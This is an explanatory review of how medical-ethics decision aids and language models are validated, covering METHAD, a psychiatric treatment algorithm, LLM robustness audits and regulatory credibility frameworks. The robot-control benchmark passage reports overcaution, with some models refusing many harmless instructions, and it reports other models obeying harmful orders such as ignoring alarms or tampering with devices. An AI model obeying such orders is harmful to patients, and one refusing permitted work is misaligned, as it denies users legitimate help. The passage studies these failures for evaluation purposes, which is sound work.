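The database contained 69 cases. Meier and colleagues used three-fold cross-validation, splitting the cases in three different ways and each time training on two thirds and testing on the remaining third. Every split had the same mix of case types. Because the genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten models on each split and averaged the results.

METHAD's output differed from the label by an average of 0.11 on the training cases and 0.23 on the test cases. The team also counted outputs of 0.5 or more as approval and lower outputs as rejection. By this measure, METHAD agreed with the labels on 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases.

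The team points out that the two measures can diverge. A label of 0.6 and an output of 0.45 are close but count as a disagreement, while a label of 1.0 and an output of 0.55 count as an agreement even though METHAD's output is almost neutral and the ethicists are certain.

A gap between training and test results is normal with so little data. Each training set contained about 46 of the 69 cases, and the genetic algorithm could adjust 54 connections, so it could easily fit peculiarities of individual cases. The 75% test result is more relevant to a new patient, but it is limited evidence for several reasons.

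The 75% agreement rate is uncertain partly because of chance. If all 69 cases are pooled, 75% corresponds to about 52 agreements, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 64% to 84%. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the cases as a random sample of the dilemmas that arise in a hospital, whereas editors choose cases for teaching collections to illustrate a point.

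The figure also needs a baseline. If 52 of the 69 labels favoured the intervention, a program that recommended every intervention regardless of the facts would have scored 75%. The 2022 article does not report how many labels were on each side. The balance may have been uneven, since Meier (2026) reports in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that patient autonomy favoured the intervention in the vast majority of training cases. The ethicists may still have rejected many of those interventions as futile, so the number of positive labels would need to be published to settle the question.

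A fairer baseline would be a simple rule that any junior doctor could apply, such as following the patient's wishes if the patient has full capacity and otherwise choosing the medically better option. If this rule also reached 75%, learning 54 weights would have little point.

Another possible problem is leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into the training set. To give the algorithm more to learn from, the team added copies of cases with one value changed. Suppose the test set includes a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion, and the training set includes the same patient with a slightly smaller expected gain in life expectancy. A model could get the test case right by repeating the answer it learned for the training case. The usual precaution is to keep every copy in the same set as its original. The article doesn't say whether the team did this, or whether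 the 69 cases include altered copies. If they do, there are fewer than 69 independent cases and the interval above is too narrow.

We can't yet tell from the 75% agreement figure whether METHAD has learned to balance the principles or mostly repeats the most common answer. None of this shows that its true agreement is lower.

### Competent patients who refuse

METHAD made its most serious mistakes with fully competent patients who refused highly beneficial treatment, the kind of patient MedEthEx was built for. Its outputs for treating them against their will were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the labels. For example, a label of 0.1 would correspond to an output between 0.4 and 0.7, which ranges from weak opposition to clear support for forced treatment. MedEthEx could at worst have advised another conversation, because it had no option to override the patient.

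Meier and colleagues trace the error to the training cases. In many of them, treatment was likely to extend life considerably and had few side effects, and the correct answer was usually to treat. Patients tend to want such treatments, so their wishes and their medical interests mostly agreed. According to Meier, patients refused treatment in too few cases for the algorithm to learn that autonomy can override everything else. A weighted sum on MedEthEx's scale could not have expressed this veto, but the proof of that does not apply to METHAD, which passes its sums through several S-shaped functions.

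The team responded by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive. In one example after this correction, a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment. METHAD's output first rises sharply because the medical benefit is enormous, then falls as the patient's capacity takes effect, and the system finally recommends not intervening.

This is reasonable training practice, but it weakens the test in the same way as raising a certainty factor after a failed comparison. The published results for refusals are the best of any case type, with 100% agreement in training and 92% in the test. They probably include the added variations, although the article doesn't say so. If they do, the team repaired the model for these cases before measuring its performance on them. Any leakage from altered copies would also be greatest for refusals.

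A few corrected examples don't prove that the veto now holds in every case. A tester could check this more directly by holding constant the METHAD inputs that describe a competent, well-informed adult who refuses, varying all the other inputs, including expected benefit and side effects, and looking for any output of 0.5 or more. This would treat respect for competent refusal as a requirement, like the fire requirement for the smart home, so a single counterexample would be enough to reject the model.

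The mistake isn't limited to fuzzy cognitive maps. Meier describes an early test of ChatGPT on the case of a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section. The chatbot's answer implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake was ethically equivalent to doing so to save the baby. Meier objects that only the danger to the baby could justify overriding it. One prompt to one early model proves little about language models in general, but it suggests that validators should always include refusals by competent patients in their test cases.

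### What the average hides

The results by case type vary far more than the overall figure suggests:

| Case type | Cases | Mean deviation in test | Agreement in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 0.18 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawal of treatment | 14 | 0.17 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 0.22 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 0.23 | 75% |
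| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 0.25 | 68% |
| Request or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 0.30 | 27% |

METHAD did worse than chance on the mental health cases, but three cases are too few to support any conclusion except that nobody should use it in mental health yet. Its 60% agreement with the ethicists on futile treatment is more worrying. The ethicists probably rejected most of these treatments, and if so, a program that always answered "no" would have done better.

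The average also combines two kinds of mistake. Wrongly recommending an intervention could lead to unwanted treatment, and wrongly opposing one could deny a patient treatment she needs. The article gives no separate figures for them, so a hospital can't tell which is more common. An average also doesn't show a consistent error in one small group of cases. If METHAD had got every case wrong in a group of five refusals by competent patients, and performed normally otherwise, its overall agreement would have dropped by only about five percentage points.

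*METHAD*, the project's web page by Meier, Hein and colleagues, repeats the overall averages and presents the competent patient's refusal as an example of the program at work. It doesn't mention that refusals caused the largest errors, so a clinician who read only this page would miss the evaluation's most useful finding.

Meier calls the 75% a good result for a pilot study but says that clinical use would require much higher agreement. He concludes that people should make real decisions for now, and that such programs may already be useful for teaching.

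### A larger test in psychiatry

Grobler and Van Staden tested a different kind of decision aid on many more judgments. As Grobler and Van Staden (2022), in *Algorithmic Assessments in Deciding on Voluntary, Assisted or Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment*, explain, their algorithm helps clinicians in South Africa apply the country's Mental Health Care Act. It is closer to a flow chart than to METHAD. The clinician answers questions about the patient's capacity to consent, her willingness to accept treatment and the risks to herself and others, and one of 56 paths leads to one of four outcomes:

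- voluntary treatment;
- assisted treatment, for patients who can't give consent but are not unwilling;
- involuntary treatment;
- no psychiatric treatment, because it isn't needed or isn't a priority.

The rules come from a statute, so the study tests legal classification more than ethical judgment. It is still relevant because the decision requires weighing autonomy against protection from harm, and because the study's design makes it possible to check whether different users get the same answer, which METHAD's evaluation did not do.

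Three senior psychiatrists who had not seen the algorithm provided the reference classifications. Each classified 135 written case narratives alone, and they then discussed the cases to reach a consensus. The participants were 294 trainees, of whom 277 were close to qualifying as doctors and 17 were training as psychiatrists. After a lecture and four practice cases, each trainee applied the algorithm to up to 15 narratives. The analysis covered 131 narratives and 4,052 applications of the algorithm.

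| Outcome according to the panel | Narratives | Accuracy | Share of these cases identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 37 | 94% | 89% |
| Assisted | 32 | 92% | 82% |
| Involuntary | 33 | 88% | 87% |
| No treatment | 29 | 86% | 59% |

The accuracy figures for each outcome overstate the algorithm's performance because they also count every case in which the trainees correctly ruled that outcome out. A trainee who never chose "no treatment" would miss all 29 cases in that category but still be 78% accurate on it, because the other 102 of the 131 narratives belong to other categories. The average agreement with the panel per narrative, 79.9%, is a better measure of how often the advice was right.

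The errors were also unevenly distributed. For narratives in which the panel favoured no treatment, 134 of 609 applications, or 22%, led to involuntary treatment. Grobler and Van Staden suggest that clinicians may feel they have to offer a service, which could explain an unnecessary offer of voluntary care, but compulsory treatment is much more serious for the patient. For narratives in which the panel favoured involuntary treatment, 80 of 1,051 applications, or about 8%, led to no treatment. For those in which it favoured voluntary treatment, only 4 of 1,311 applications led to involuntary treatment.

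Agreement among the trainees was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.66 for the outcomes and 0.45 for the paths that led to them. Everyone had the same text and flow chart, so the differences must come mainly from how people answered the chart's questions. Trainees often reached the same outcome by different paths, which matters if a clinician has to give reasons for detaining someone.

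METHAD's users would face similar questions about capacity, risk and benefit. When the developers evaluated METHAD, they entered all the values themselves, so the 75% does not reflect the disagreement between users that would probably arise on a real ward.

The South African study had no comparison group of trainees who worked without the algorithm, and Grobler and Van Staden call for a randomised trial to test whether the algorithm improves on ordinary assessment. They also recommend tests with real patients, because the narratives supplied all the information that a clinician would normally have to obtain, sometimes from a person in crisis.

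### How far ethicists agree with each other

A model can't agree with ethicists more consistently than they agree among themselves. Anderson and colleagues dealt with this limit by training MedEthEx only on consensus cases. The 2022 METHAD article gives no figure for how often its ethicists agreed with each other or with the textbooks, so the 75% is hard to interpret.

A simple calculation shows how much the missing figure matters. Suppose ethicists judge independently, and on every yes-or-no case each has the same probability *q* of giving the answer most of the profession would give. Two ethicists then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

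| Chance that an ethicist gives the majority answer | How often two ethicists agree | What 75% agreement would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | about 75% | the model agrees with an ethicist as often as a colleague would |
| 95% | about 91% | the model is well behind a colleague |

If an ethicist gives the profession's majority answer in 85% of cases, even a model that always gave the majority answer would match that ethicist's labels only 85% of the time. Requiring 95% agreement would then reward a model for copying the ethicist's personal views.

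Validators can raise agreement by choosing clearer cases, but the result then applies only to clear cases. Grobler and Van Staden removed ambiguous narratives and refined others until their three psychiatrists agreed on every remaining case. This gave them a firm standard for testing whether trainees could use the algorithm. But the 79.9% comes from cases selected for having a clear answer, and agreement on the discarded ones would probably have been lower.

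For a model like METHAD, a better test would have several ethicists from outside the project label the same new cases without consulting each other or seeing the model's output. The validator could then compare how often the model agrees with each ethicist to how often the ethicists agree with one another. The test should keep the cases on which the ethicists disagree and record the disagreement. On those cases, an output near 0.5 would reflect the profession's views more accurately than a confident answer that happened to match one ethicist.

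## Testing whether a language model's ethical advice is robust

Structural checks and model checking both start from a list of rules, facts and actions, which a language model doesn't have. It computes its answers from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can identify which of them represent a rule such as "accept a competent refusal". Clinicians can describe the same refusal in endless ways, so testers can't check every input. Even the same description can produce different answers, because language models normally select each word partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the selection is, but even the lowest setting, 0, doesn't guarantee identical answers.

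Testers change the prompt in controlled ways and count how often the advice changes. Like any testing on sample cases, this can't prove a model has no faults.

### Five tests and three measures

| What the tester changes | Example from the refusal dilemma | The advice should |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the same text, ten times | stay the same |
| Wording | "declines her tablet" becomes "won't take her pill" | stay the same |
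| Order or labels of the options | "try again" comes before "accept" | stay the same |
| A detail that should not matter | the patient is a lawyer instead of a cleaner | stay the same |
| A fact that should matter | she thinks her heart tablet is a sleeping pill | change |

*Repeat agreement* is the share of pairs of runs on the same prompt that give the same answer. If there are two possible answers and *k* of *n* runs give one of them, it is

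[*k*(*k* − 1) + (*n* − *k*)(*n* − *k* − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Ten runs that split eight to two have a repeat agreement of 58/90, or 64%.

The *flip rate* is the share of prompts whose answer changes after an alteration that should make no difference. Some answers change by chance, so a tester should compare this rate with the rate of changes when the same prompts are repeated unaltered.

*Sensitivity to relevant facts* is the share of cases in which the answer changes as it should after a decisive fact changes. This measure needs a referent, because someone has to decide beforehand which facts are decisive. Repeat agreement doesn't need one, which makes it easier to measure but less informative. For example, a model that answers "accept" to everything has perfect repeat agreement, a flip rate of 0 and no sensitivity.

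A model can be accurate overall and still give unstable advice, as an invented example shows. A tester gives a model 20 cases in which a patient refuses treatment. Ethicists would accept the refusal in ten cases and try again to persuade the patient in the other ten. The model gets 18 right, or 90%, and in both errors it accepts a refusal that the ethicists would not. The tester then reverses the order of the options. The model again gets 18 right, but its two errors are now on different patients. Its advice has therefore changed for four of the 20 patients, a flip rate of 20%, while its accuracy has stayed at 90%.

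The tester next edits the ten cases in which the model correctly accepted a patient's refusal, adding that the patient has mistaken the tablet for something else. All ten answers should change to "try again", but only four do. The original 20 cases couldn't reveal this because no two of them differed only in what the patient understood.

### Sixty cases and five models

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, wrote 60 short dilemmas for an audit of this kind. The set has 20 dilemmas on clinical practice, 20 on technology and AI, 10 on research ethics, and 10 on public health and policy. Half the descriptions have 18 words or fewer, and every case ends with a yes-or-no question about a proposed action.

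Five models each received every case three times, at temperature 0. Every run used the same prompt, with instructions to answer "yes" or "no" and give a confidence between 0 and 1 and a reason. The cases had no set correct answers, so "yes" means only that the model endorsed the proposed action.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Same answer in all three runs | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 85% of cases | 0.85 |
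| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 100% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 95% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17% | 100% | 0.80 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer one case in all three runs, which left 59 cases for comparing the models. On average, a pair of models agreed on 79% of these cases. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.55. Kappa is much lower than 79% because models that mostly answer "no" would often agree by chance.

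The five models disagreed on 27 of the 59 cases. In 13 of these, Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, was the only one to differ, and it accounted for all the statistically significant differences in how often models said "yes". The other four still disagreed among themselves on 14 cases, about a quarter of the total. A hospital's choice of supplier would therefore affect the advice its clinicians get, even if it considered only large models.

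The table also shows why repeat agreement and stated confidence are not enough to establish robustness. Llama-3-8B never changed an answer, but it answered "no" five times out of six. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the highest confidence figures and changed its answer in six cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the lowest and changed none. Models can also give the same answer for different reasons. In two of seven sampled cases where every model answered "no", their main justifications differed materially.

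Three researchers independently rated the difficulty of each case and tagged the principles at stake before they agreed on final labels. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha for difficulty and Fleiss' kappa for each principle, and published the figures in a supplement. High agreement would support the labels but not the models' advice, because the researchers never judged what should be done in each case. The difficulty labels also did not predict where the models would disagree, since agreement between models was 75% on the 17 easy cases and 80% on the eight hard ones.

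Mitsuyama and colleagues acknowledge that their panel had no trained clinical ethicist and that the researcher who drafted the cases also helped label them. They used only English and one prompt, and the short case descriptions leave out most of what an ethics consultation would consider. Three runs provide little evidence about stability over months. All five developers have since released newer models, so the percentages apply to the versions tested and may not hold for newer ones.

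### Rewording a case and reversing its values

Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 is a fairly easy test. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models ten times per case at temperature 1.0, where chance plays a larger part. The models included GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all newer than their counterparts in the 60-case audit but no longer the latest. Each of the 50 cases offers two recommendations that set the four principles against each other. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 candidates they reviewed.

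In 82% of the cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. For three models, the researchers also rewrote the sentences expressing the patient's values. The flip rate was 3% when they changed nothing, stayed below 9% however heavily they reworded the text, and rose to 23% when they reversed the values.

They take this as evidence that the models respond to values more than to phrasing, and the comparison supports them. But 77% of the answers stayed the same after the reversal. That share may be reasonable if other facts still favoured the original choice in those cases, but too high if the patient's wishes should have decided the matter. Testers can't distinguish these possibilities from the flip rate alone, so they would need to mark beforehand which answers ought to change.

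Shelly Soffer and her co-authors altered familiar puzzles and medical ethics cases to find answers that stayed the same when they should have changed. In a passage of their 2025 paper reprinted by the news site Mind Matters (2025), they report that models often gave the "expected" answer instead of adapting to the details. In a Mount Sinai press release, Soffer calls these "blind spots that clinicians can't afford". A model with this fault can still have excellent repeat agreement, because it gives the answer to the same well-known case every time.

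*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that very slight changes to the labels of the options can also alter conclusions about a model's moral preferences. The models were older, including the small LLaMa2-7B-chat, and the dilemmas were not medical.

### Patients who differ only in who they are

Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, tested whether details that should not matter affect a language model's choices. On 8 October 2025 they had OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest make 30,618 choices between two patients competing for a scarce service, such as home monitoring or a fast-track appointment. They told the model that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit.

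The model chose the patient listed first 76.6% of the time. After balancing for position, so that two patients with the same reference details would each have a 50% chance, Gandhi and Balas estimated these effects:

| Patient detail | Compared with | Change in chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | +30.7 points |
| Black | White | +16.3 points |
| Asian | White | +12.8 points |
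| High-status occupation | hourly or service work | −19.5 points |
| Friend of a hospital leader | no connection | −19.4 points |
| Major donor | non-donor | −18.0 points |

Hospitals have sometimes favoured donors and prominent patients, and the model did the reverse. Some ethical theories would support giving priority to groups that have had worse access to care. Gandhi and Balas accept that people could interpret some of the patterns differently, but object that the model applied such a policy without stating it.

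The size of the effects calls for some caution because the model had to choose between patients who were equal in every relevant way. Any such choice has to rest on something irrelevant, so a fair clinician might draw lots. The experiment shows how the model breaks ties, but not whether it would pass over a sicker patient because she was a donor.

Models can also show bias when they don't have to break a tie. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises work by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's identity but kept the clinical facts the same. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups than for other groups. These are clinical recommendations, but an unneeded psychiatric assessment also burdens the patient and raises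 a question of justice.

### Harmful orders to a care robot

A language model that controls a robot can itself act on bad advice. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (April 2026), Nakao and Takemoto gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions in a simulated patient room. The instructions fell into nine categories of 30, including delaying an emergency response, breaching privacy, stealing supplies and tampering with medical devices. One instruction was to ignore a sounding alarm. The model could refuse or choose among 11 robot skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object.

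A response counted as a violation if it broke at least one of the American Medical Association's nine principles of medical ethics. The average violation rate was 54.4%, and the rates for individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

| Model family | Mean violation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude | 13.5% |
| Gemini | 28.0% |
| GPT | 36.9% |
| Qwen | 63.4% |
| Gemma | 64.4% |
| Llama | 80.7% |

The GPT average includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model with a rate of 93.3%. Newer models generally did better. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, larger ones also did better. The median rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for proprietary ones. This is awkward for hospitals, because privacy rules may lead them to choose a model they can run on their own computers.

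Extra training on medical material did not reliably reduce violations. Seven of the 14 medical models had lower violation rates than their general-purpose counterparts. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly lowered the average violation rate among the 17 worst models only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also made one small medical model, medgemma-4b-it, refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

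Nakao and Takemoto tested harmless instructions because otherwise a robot that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Most models passed, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of the harmless requests. The models tested date from January 2024 to April 2026, so the newest ones are missing. The benchmark also measures obedience to bad orders, but a model could refuse all 270 of them and still handle a patient's refusal of medicine badly.

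The largest weakness is the reliance on language models to determine which instructions were harmful. GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it wrote the instructions, and GPT-5 classified all 270 as violations of medical ethics, although it could have answered "none" for any of them. This result could mean that every instruction was harmful or that GPT-5 would label any instruction a violation. Including harmless instructions would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

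At least one instruction to the robot is debatable. The benchmark classes an order to immediately increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine as unauthorised tampering, but it doesn't identify the speaker, and a doctor might give the same order in an emergency. A panel of clinicians could have removed such items or added the missing context.

GPT-5.4 then judged the responses, including its own. The two researchers checked 45 of more than 19,000 responses by hand and found GPT-5.4's scores broadly right. They acknowledge that they did not formally measure agreement with human raters and that related models may share biases. But favouritism towards GPT models wouldn't explain Claude's lead.

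### Language models as judges of ethics

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models' scores of ethical advice match people's scores in *MedConstBench*. They had ten open-weight models answer 800 medical ethics items, and the other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria, three for each of four principles. Three people also scored 100 items. A single model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the human average, while the panel of nine reached 0.76.

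A panel is better than one judge. Yang and colleagues also call 0.76 close to the human ceiling of 0.79, the agreement among their annotators, but that ceiling is too low because an average of three people is more reliable than any one of them. If 0.79 is the typical correlation between two annotators, the Spearman–Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92. A perfect judge could then reach a correlation of about √0.92 = 0.96 with that average, so the panel has considerable room to improve. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all nine models share.

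The main experiment varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a deployer places before every conversation. On a set of 400 clinical dilemmas, eight of the ten models got their best overall score with instructions based on World Health Organization guidance. The same instructions lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25. A hospital that edits its system prompt therefore needs to test the model again. If it keeps editing until the model passes the test cases, it also needs new cases, as a developer does after tuning certainty factors to pass a comparison.

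### Knowledge, stability and endorsement

A benchmark in this field often measures only whether a model knows the principles, only whether its advice is stable, or only whether experts endorse its advice. The results can lead readers to draw conclusions about the two properties that the benchmark didn't measure.

The *MedConstBench* criteria mostly reward knowledge. They check whether an answer considers consent, identifies harms and attends to vulnerable groups, and none compares its recommendation with an agreed verdict. Results on knowledge depend on the task. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) reports that most models gave technically correct information about clinical dilemmas but failed to point out the conflict of principles. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, written explanations covered 86% of the relevant values on average, with both options given equal weight. Those prompts stated two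 opposing recommendations, which probably made the conflict easier to spot. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) tested knowledge of local rules, using 986 questions about Chinese reproductive ethics regulations and eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7. It found all of them poor at citing the rules and judged them unsafe for counselling patients on their own.

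Physicians don't necessarily agree with an answer that a model gives consistently. Chandak and colleagues asked 25 US physicians to decide the same 50 cases, and in 24 of the cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. The models were just as consistent on these cases as on the others. Whichever option a model repeated in these 24 cases, at least 30% of the physicians chose the other one. Some of them might still find the model's choice acceptable, but a patient who kept getting the same answer from the model wouldn't learn from it that doctors are divided.

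The physicians' choices also gave autonomy more weight, an estimated 43.7% for the group, compared with between 6.1% and 12.8% for GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro. These estimates depend on labels for which principles each option promotes or violates, and physicians who relabelled the cases agreed with each other only 59% of the time. With the new labels, GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians, but the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. Refusals by competent patients, which also caused METHAD's worst errors, are an obvious place to look for the effects of giving autonomy so little weight.

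Endorsement is the hardest of the three to measure. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, a 2024 preprint, three models agreed with each other on 76.8% of questions. Physicians agreed with the models on 57.9% and with each other on only 55.9%. By this measure, a model matches a physician's views as well as another physician does, but the models wrote the questions, and physicians are not ethicists.

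Studies that directly compare language models with ethicists are small. Mitsuyama and colleagues describe one in which six ethicists assessed GPT-4's responses to eight complex cases and reported limits in how it handled nuance and context. GPT-4 is now several generations old. As with METHAD, a better test would use ethicists from outside the project. It would also have them judge the reasons given for the advice, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

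### A rule layer over a language model

Dyoub and Lisi propose using their fuzzy rules to check a language model's output. After the model drafts a response, the system uses the rules to assess its ethical risk and blocks or flags the draft if the risk exceeds a threshold. In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Lennerz (2026) similarly calls for ethical reasoning modules that people can audit and explicit conditions under which a human overrides the system.

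The advantage is that a hospital could require that the robot never pressure a competent, informed patient who has refused, and prove that the rules enforce this. But the proof takes the facts supplied to the rules as given. Dyoub and Lisi leave combined systems to future work and do not explain how to turn free text into a severity score and a mental score.

Suppose a nurse writes of a patient with an illness of medium severity, "Quiet and tearful this morning, but followed everything I said." Under the original rules, the robot accepts the patient's refusal if the program that reads the note records her mental condition as "good", tries again later if the program records "average", and tries again now if it records "bad". All three readings are plausible, so the program's reading of the note in effect determines the ethical decision, even though the rules applied afterward are verified.

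Errors also add up as a program extracts more facts. If it extracts each fact correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three facts right in 86% of cases that need three, and all ten right in 60% of cases that need ten. Not every mistake changes the advice, but rules that use more facts to describe patients better also give the program more chances to make a mistake.

This problem would be worse if the same language model drafted the advice and extracted the facts. If it overlooked signs of depression, the draft and the rule check would contain the same mistake and appear to confirm each other. A clinician could enter the facts instead. The recommendation would then come from the rules, and the language model would only word it.

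Another program has to identify which action the draft recommends, which may be easier. When Chandak and colleagues used a language model to extract choices from written advice, its answers matched a human reader's in all 50 sampled responses. A sample of 50 without errors is compatible with an error rate of about 6%. Those responses also chose between two stated options, whereas a real message might suggest both waiting and pressing.

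A risk threshold can also miss ethical problems in a message, because the refusal model counts only physical harm to the patient as risk. Telling the patient that her daughter will be ashamed of her if she refuses the tablet is manipulative, but it might reduce that risk. The rules would classify such a draft as "try again now" and could let it through.

Testers can at least apply the robustness measures to the extraction. They can reword the nurse's note, change the patient's occupation, and check whether the recorded facts stay the same. They can then add that the patient has confused two tablets and check whether the record changes. Clinicians can decide what the record should contain, which is often easier than agreeing on what to do. Testers still need several clinicians for this, because the South African trainees who read identical case narratives often answered the flow chart's questions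 differently.

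## Judging whether the evidence is enough for a stated clinical use

An agreement rate of 75% may be enough for one use of a model and far too low for another. Engineers who replace laboratory tests with computer simulations face the same problem. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for verifying and validating computer models of medical devices. It ties the amount of evidence required to the harm a wrong answer could do. The standard does not cover ethics, but a reviewer can apply much of its method to an ethical decision model.

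### How V&V 40 works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) builds on V&V 40 in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), its guidance for device makers. In an FDA webinar with the same title (2024), the agency's staff illustrated the method with a metal implant that might break inside a patient. An assessment has five main stages:

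1. **State the question.** It must be about the world, not the model. "Is the implant safe?" is too broad, but "Will it resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load?" is precise enough.
2. **Fix the context of use.** The description includes whether other evidence, such as a physical test, will also count.
3. **Rate the model risk.** This depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
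4. **Set goals for the evidence.** The standard gives levels of rigour for many separate factors. For the number of physical samples, the levels run from one sample to several to a statistically relevant number. Higher risk calls for a higher level.
5. **Gather the evidence and judge it.** The developer explains why the results are good enough for this use at this level of risk.

*Credibility of in silico trial technologies* (Viceconti, Juarez and Curreli, 2020) describes four parts of the evidence for medical models in general. *Verification* here means checking that the software solves the model's equations accurately. It would catch a mistake like the omission of the action rule's factor from Dyoub and Lisi's figure of 0.64 for "try again later". *Validation* compares predictions with experiments. *Uncertainty quantification* estimates how errors in the inputs affect the output. *Applicability*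 is whether the tested conditions are relevant to the intended use. For example, tests of a metal part only under light loads don't support predictions for loads heavy enough to bend it permanently.

The model risk rating is the easiest part to apply in other fields. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), an FDA draft guidance on drugs, applies it to AI in two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second, a model checks images of vials for the correct fill volume. The consequence is again high, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures a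 sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

The consequence rating depends only on the question, not on the model's role in answering it. A developer therefore can't lower this rating by promising that a person will check the output. That promise affects only the influence rating, and only if the person really does check.

As FDA staff acknowledged, the last stage of V&V 40 is an argument, and parts of it are subjective. The standard doesn't produce a final credibility score. Two reviewers could read the same file and disagree, but each would have to say which goal the model missed or why the goal was wrong.

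### The dispute over learned models

The FDA's 2023 guidance covers only models built on physics, known mechanisms or other first principles. It excludes standalone machine learning, and for hybrid models FDA staff recommended assessing the learned parts separately.

Caution is warranted because a learned model's success in one hospital may have depended on something that its developers never recorded and that differs in the next. By contrast, an engineer who predicts stress in an implant knows from physics which quantities matter, so two implants with the same shape, material and load should behave alike in any hospital.

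Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors*, argue that all four kinds of evidence can still be collected for learned models. That evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because it establishes credibility only for the conditions of the test. They recommend approving such a model for a narrow use first, retesting it periodically, and widening the use as results from new settings come in. They also concede that many mechanistic models leave out much of human physiology, so learned models differ from them less sharply than it first appears.

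Their worked example, a learned model that predicts strain in the thigh bone during a fall, doesn't test the disputed point. Its largest error on the test data was 1,282 microstrains, just under the limit of 1,300. But the "true" values came from an older mechanistic model, which the team had run over the whole permitted range of inputs. The learned model was therefore certain to have every input that affected those values. In real patients, unrecorded factors may also affect the strain.

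The FDA's 2025 draft takes a middle position. It borrows the question of interest, the context of use and the risk rating from V&V 40, but replaces the engineering tests with requirements suited to learned models, such as test data independent of the development data, confidence intervals for every performance estimate, and plans for monitoring the model after release. Both sides thus accept the risk rating and disagree mainly about how much can be concluded from a good test result.

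Ethical decision models don't fit neatly into either the physics-based or the learned category. METHAD learned its weights from cases, so the doubts about learned models apply to it directly. Dyoub and Lisi wrote their fuzzy rules by hand, but nothing like a law of physics guarantees that severity and mental condition are the only facts that matter. Suppose that 100 patients all have a severe illness and a good mental condition. Seventy have refused treatment for settled reasons and thirty have mixed up their tablets. The model receives the same inputs for all 100 and gives them the same answer, so it can be right for at most 70, however carefully the experts tune it.

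Viceconti and colleagues also limit their 2025 argument to continuous quantities such as strain. One of their checks changes each input by 1% and confirms that the output barely moves. A model that chooses between actions must fail this check near the inputs where its choice switches. For the earlier patient with medium severity and a mental condition between average and bad, the original certainty factors make the robot try again now at degrees of 0.62 and 0.38, but wait at 0.63 and 0.37. The reviewer needs to know whether clinicians would regard patients on either side of this switch as close calls, since the jump isn't a fault in itself.

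### A judgment in place of a measurement

Ethics poses a further difficulty, which affects learned and hand-written models alike. Viceconti and colleagues calculate a model's error from *n* predictions and *n* measurements:

*A* = √[Σ(*f*(*I*<sub>i</sub>) − *O*<sub>i</sub>)² / *n*]

Here *f*(*I*<sub>i</sub>) is the prediction for the inputs *I*<sub>i</sub>, and *O*<sub>i</sub> is the measured value. The whole error is attributed to the model only if the measurement uncertainty is negligible.

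In a test of an ethical decision model, a person's verdict replaces *O*<sub>i</sub>, and its uncertainty is often large, as the split votes among physicians in Chandak and colleagues' study showed. When the model and an ethicist disagree on a case that divides the profession, the number alone doesn't show which of them is wrong.

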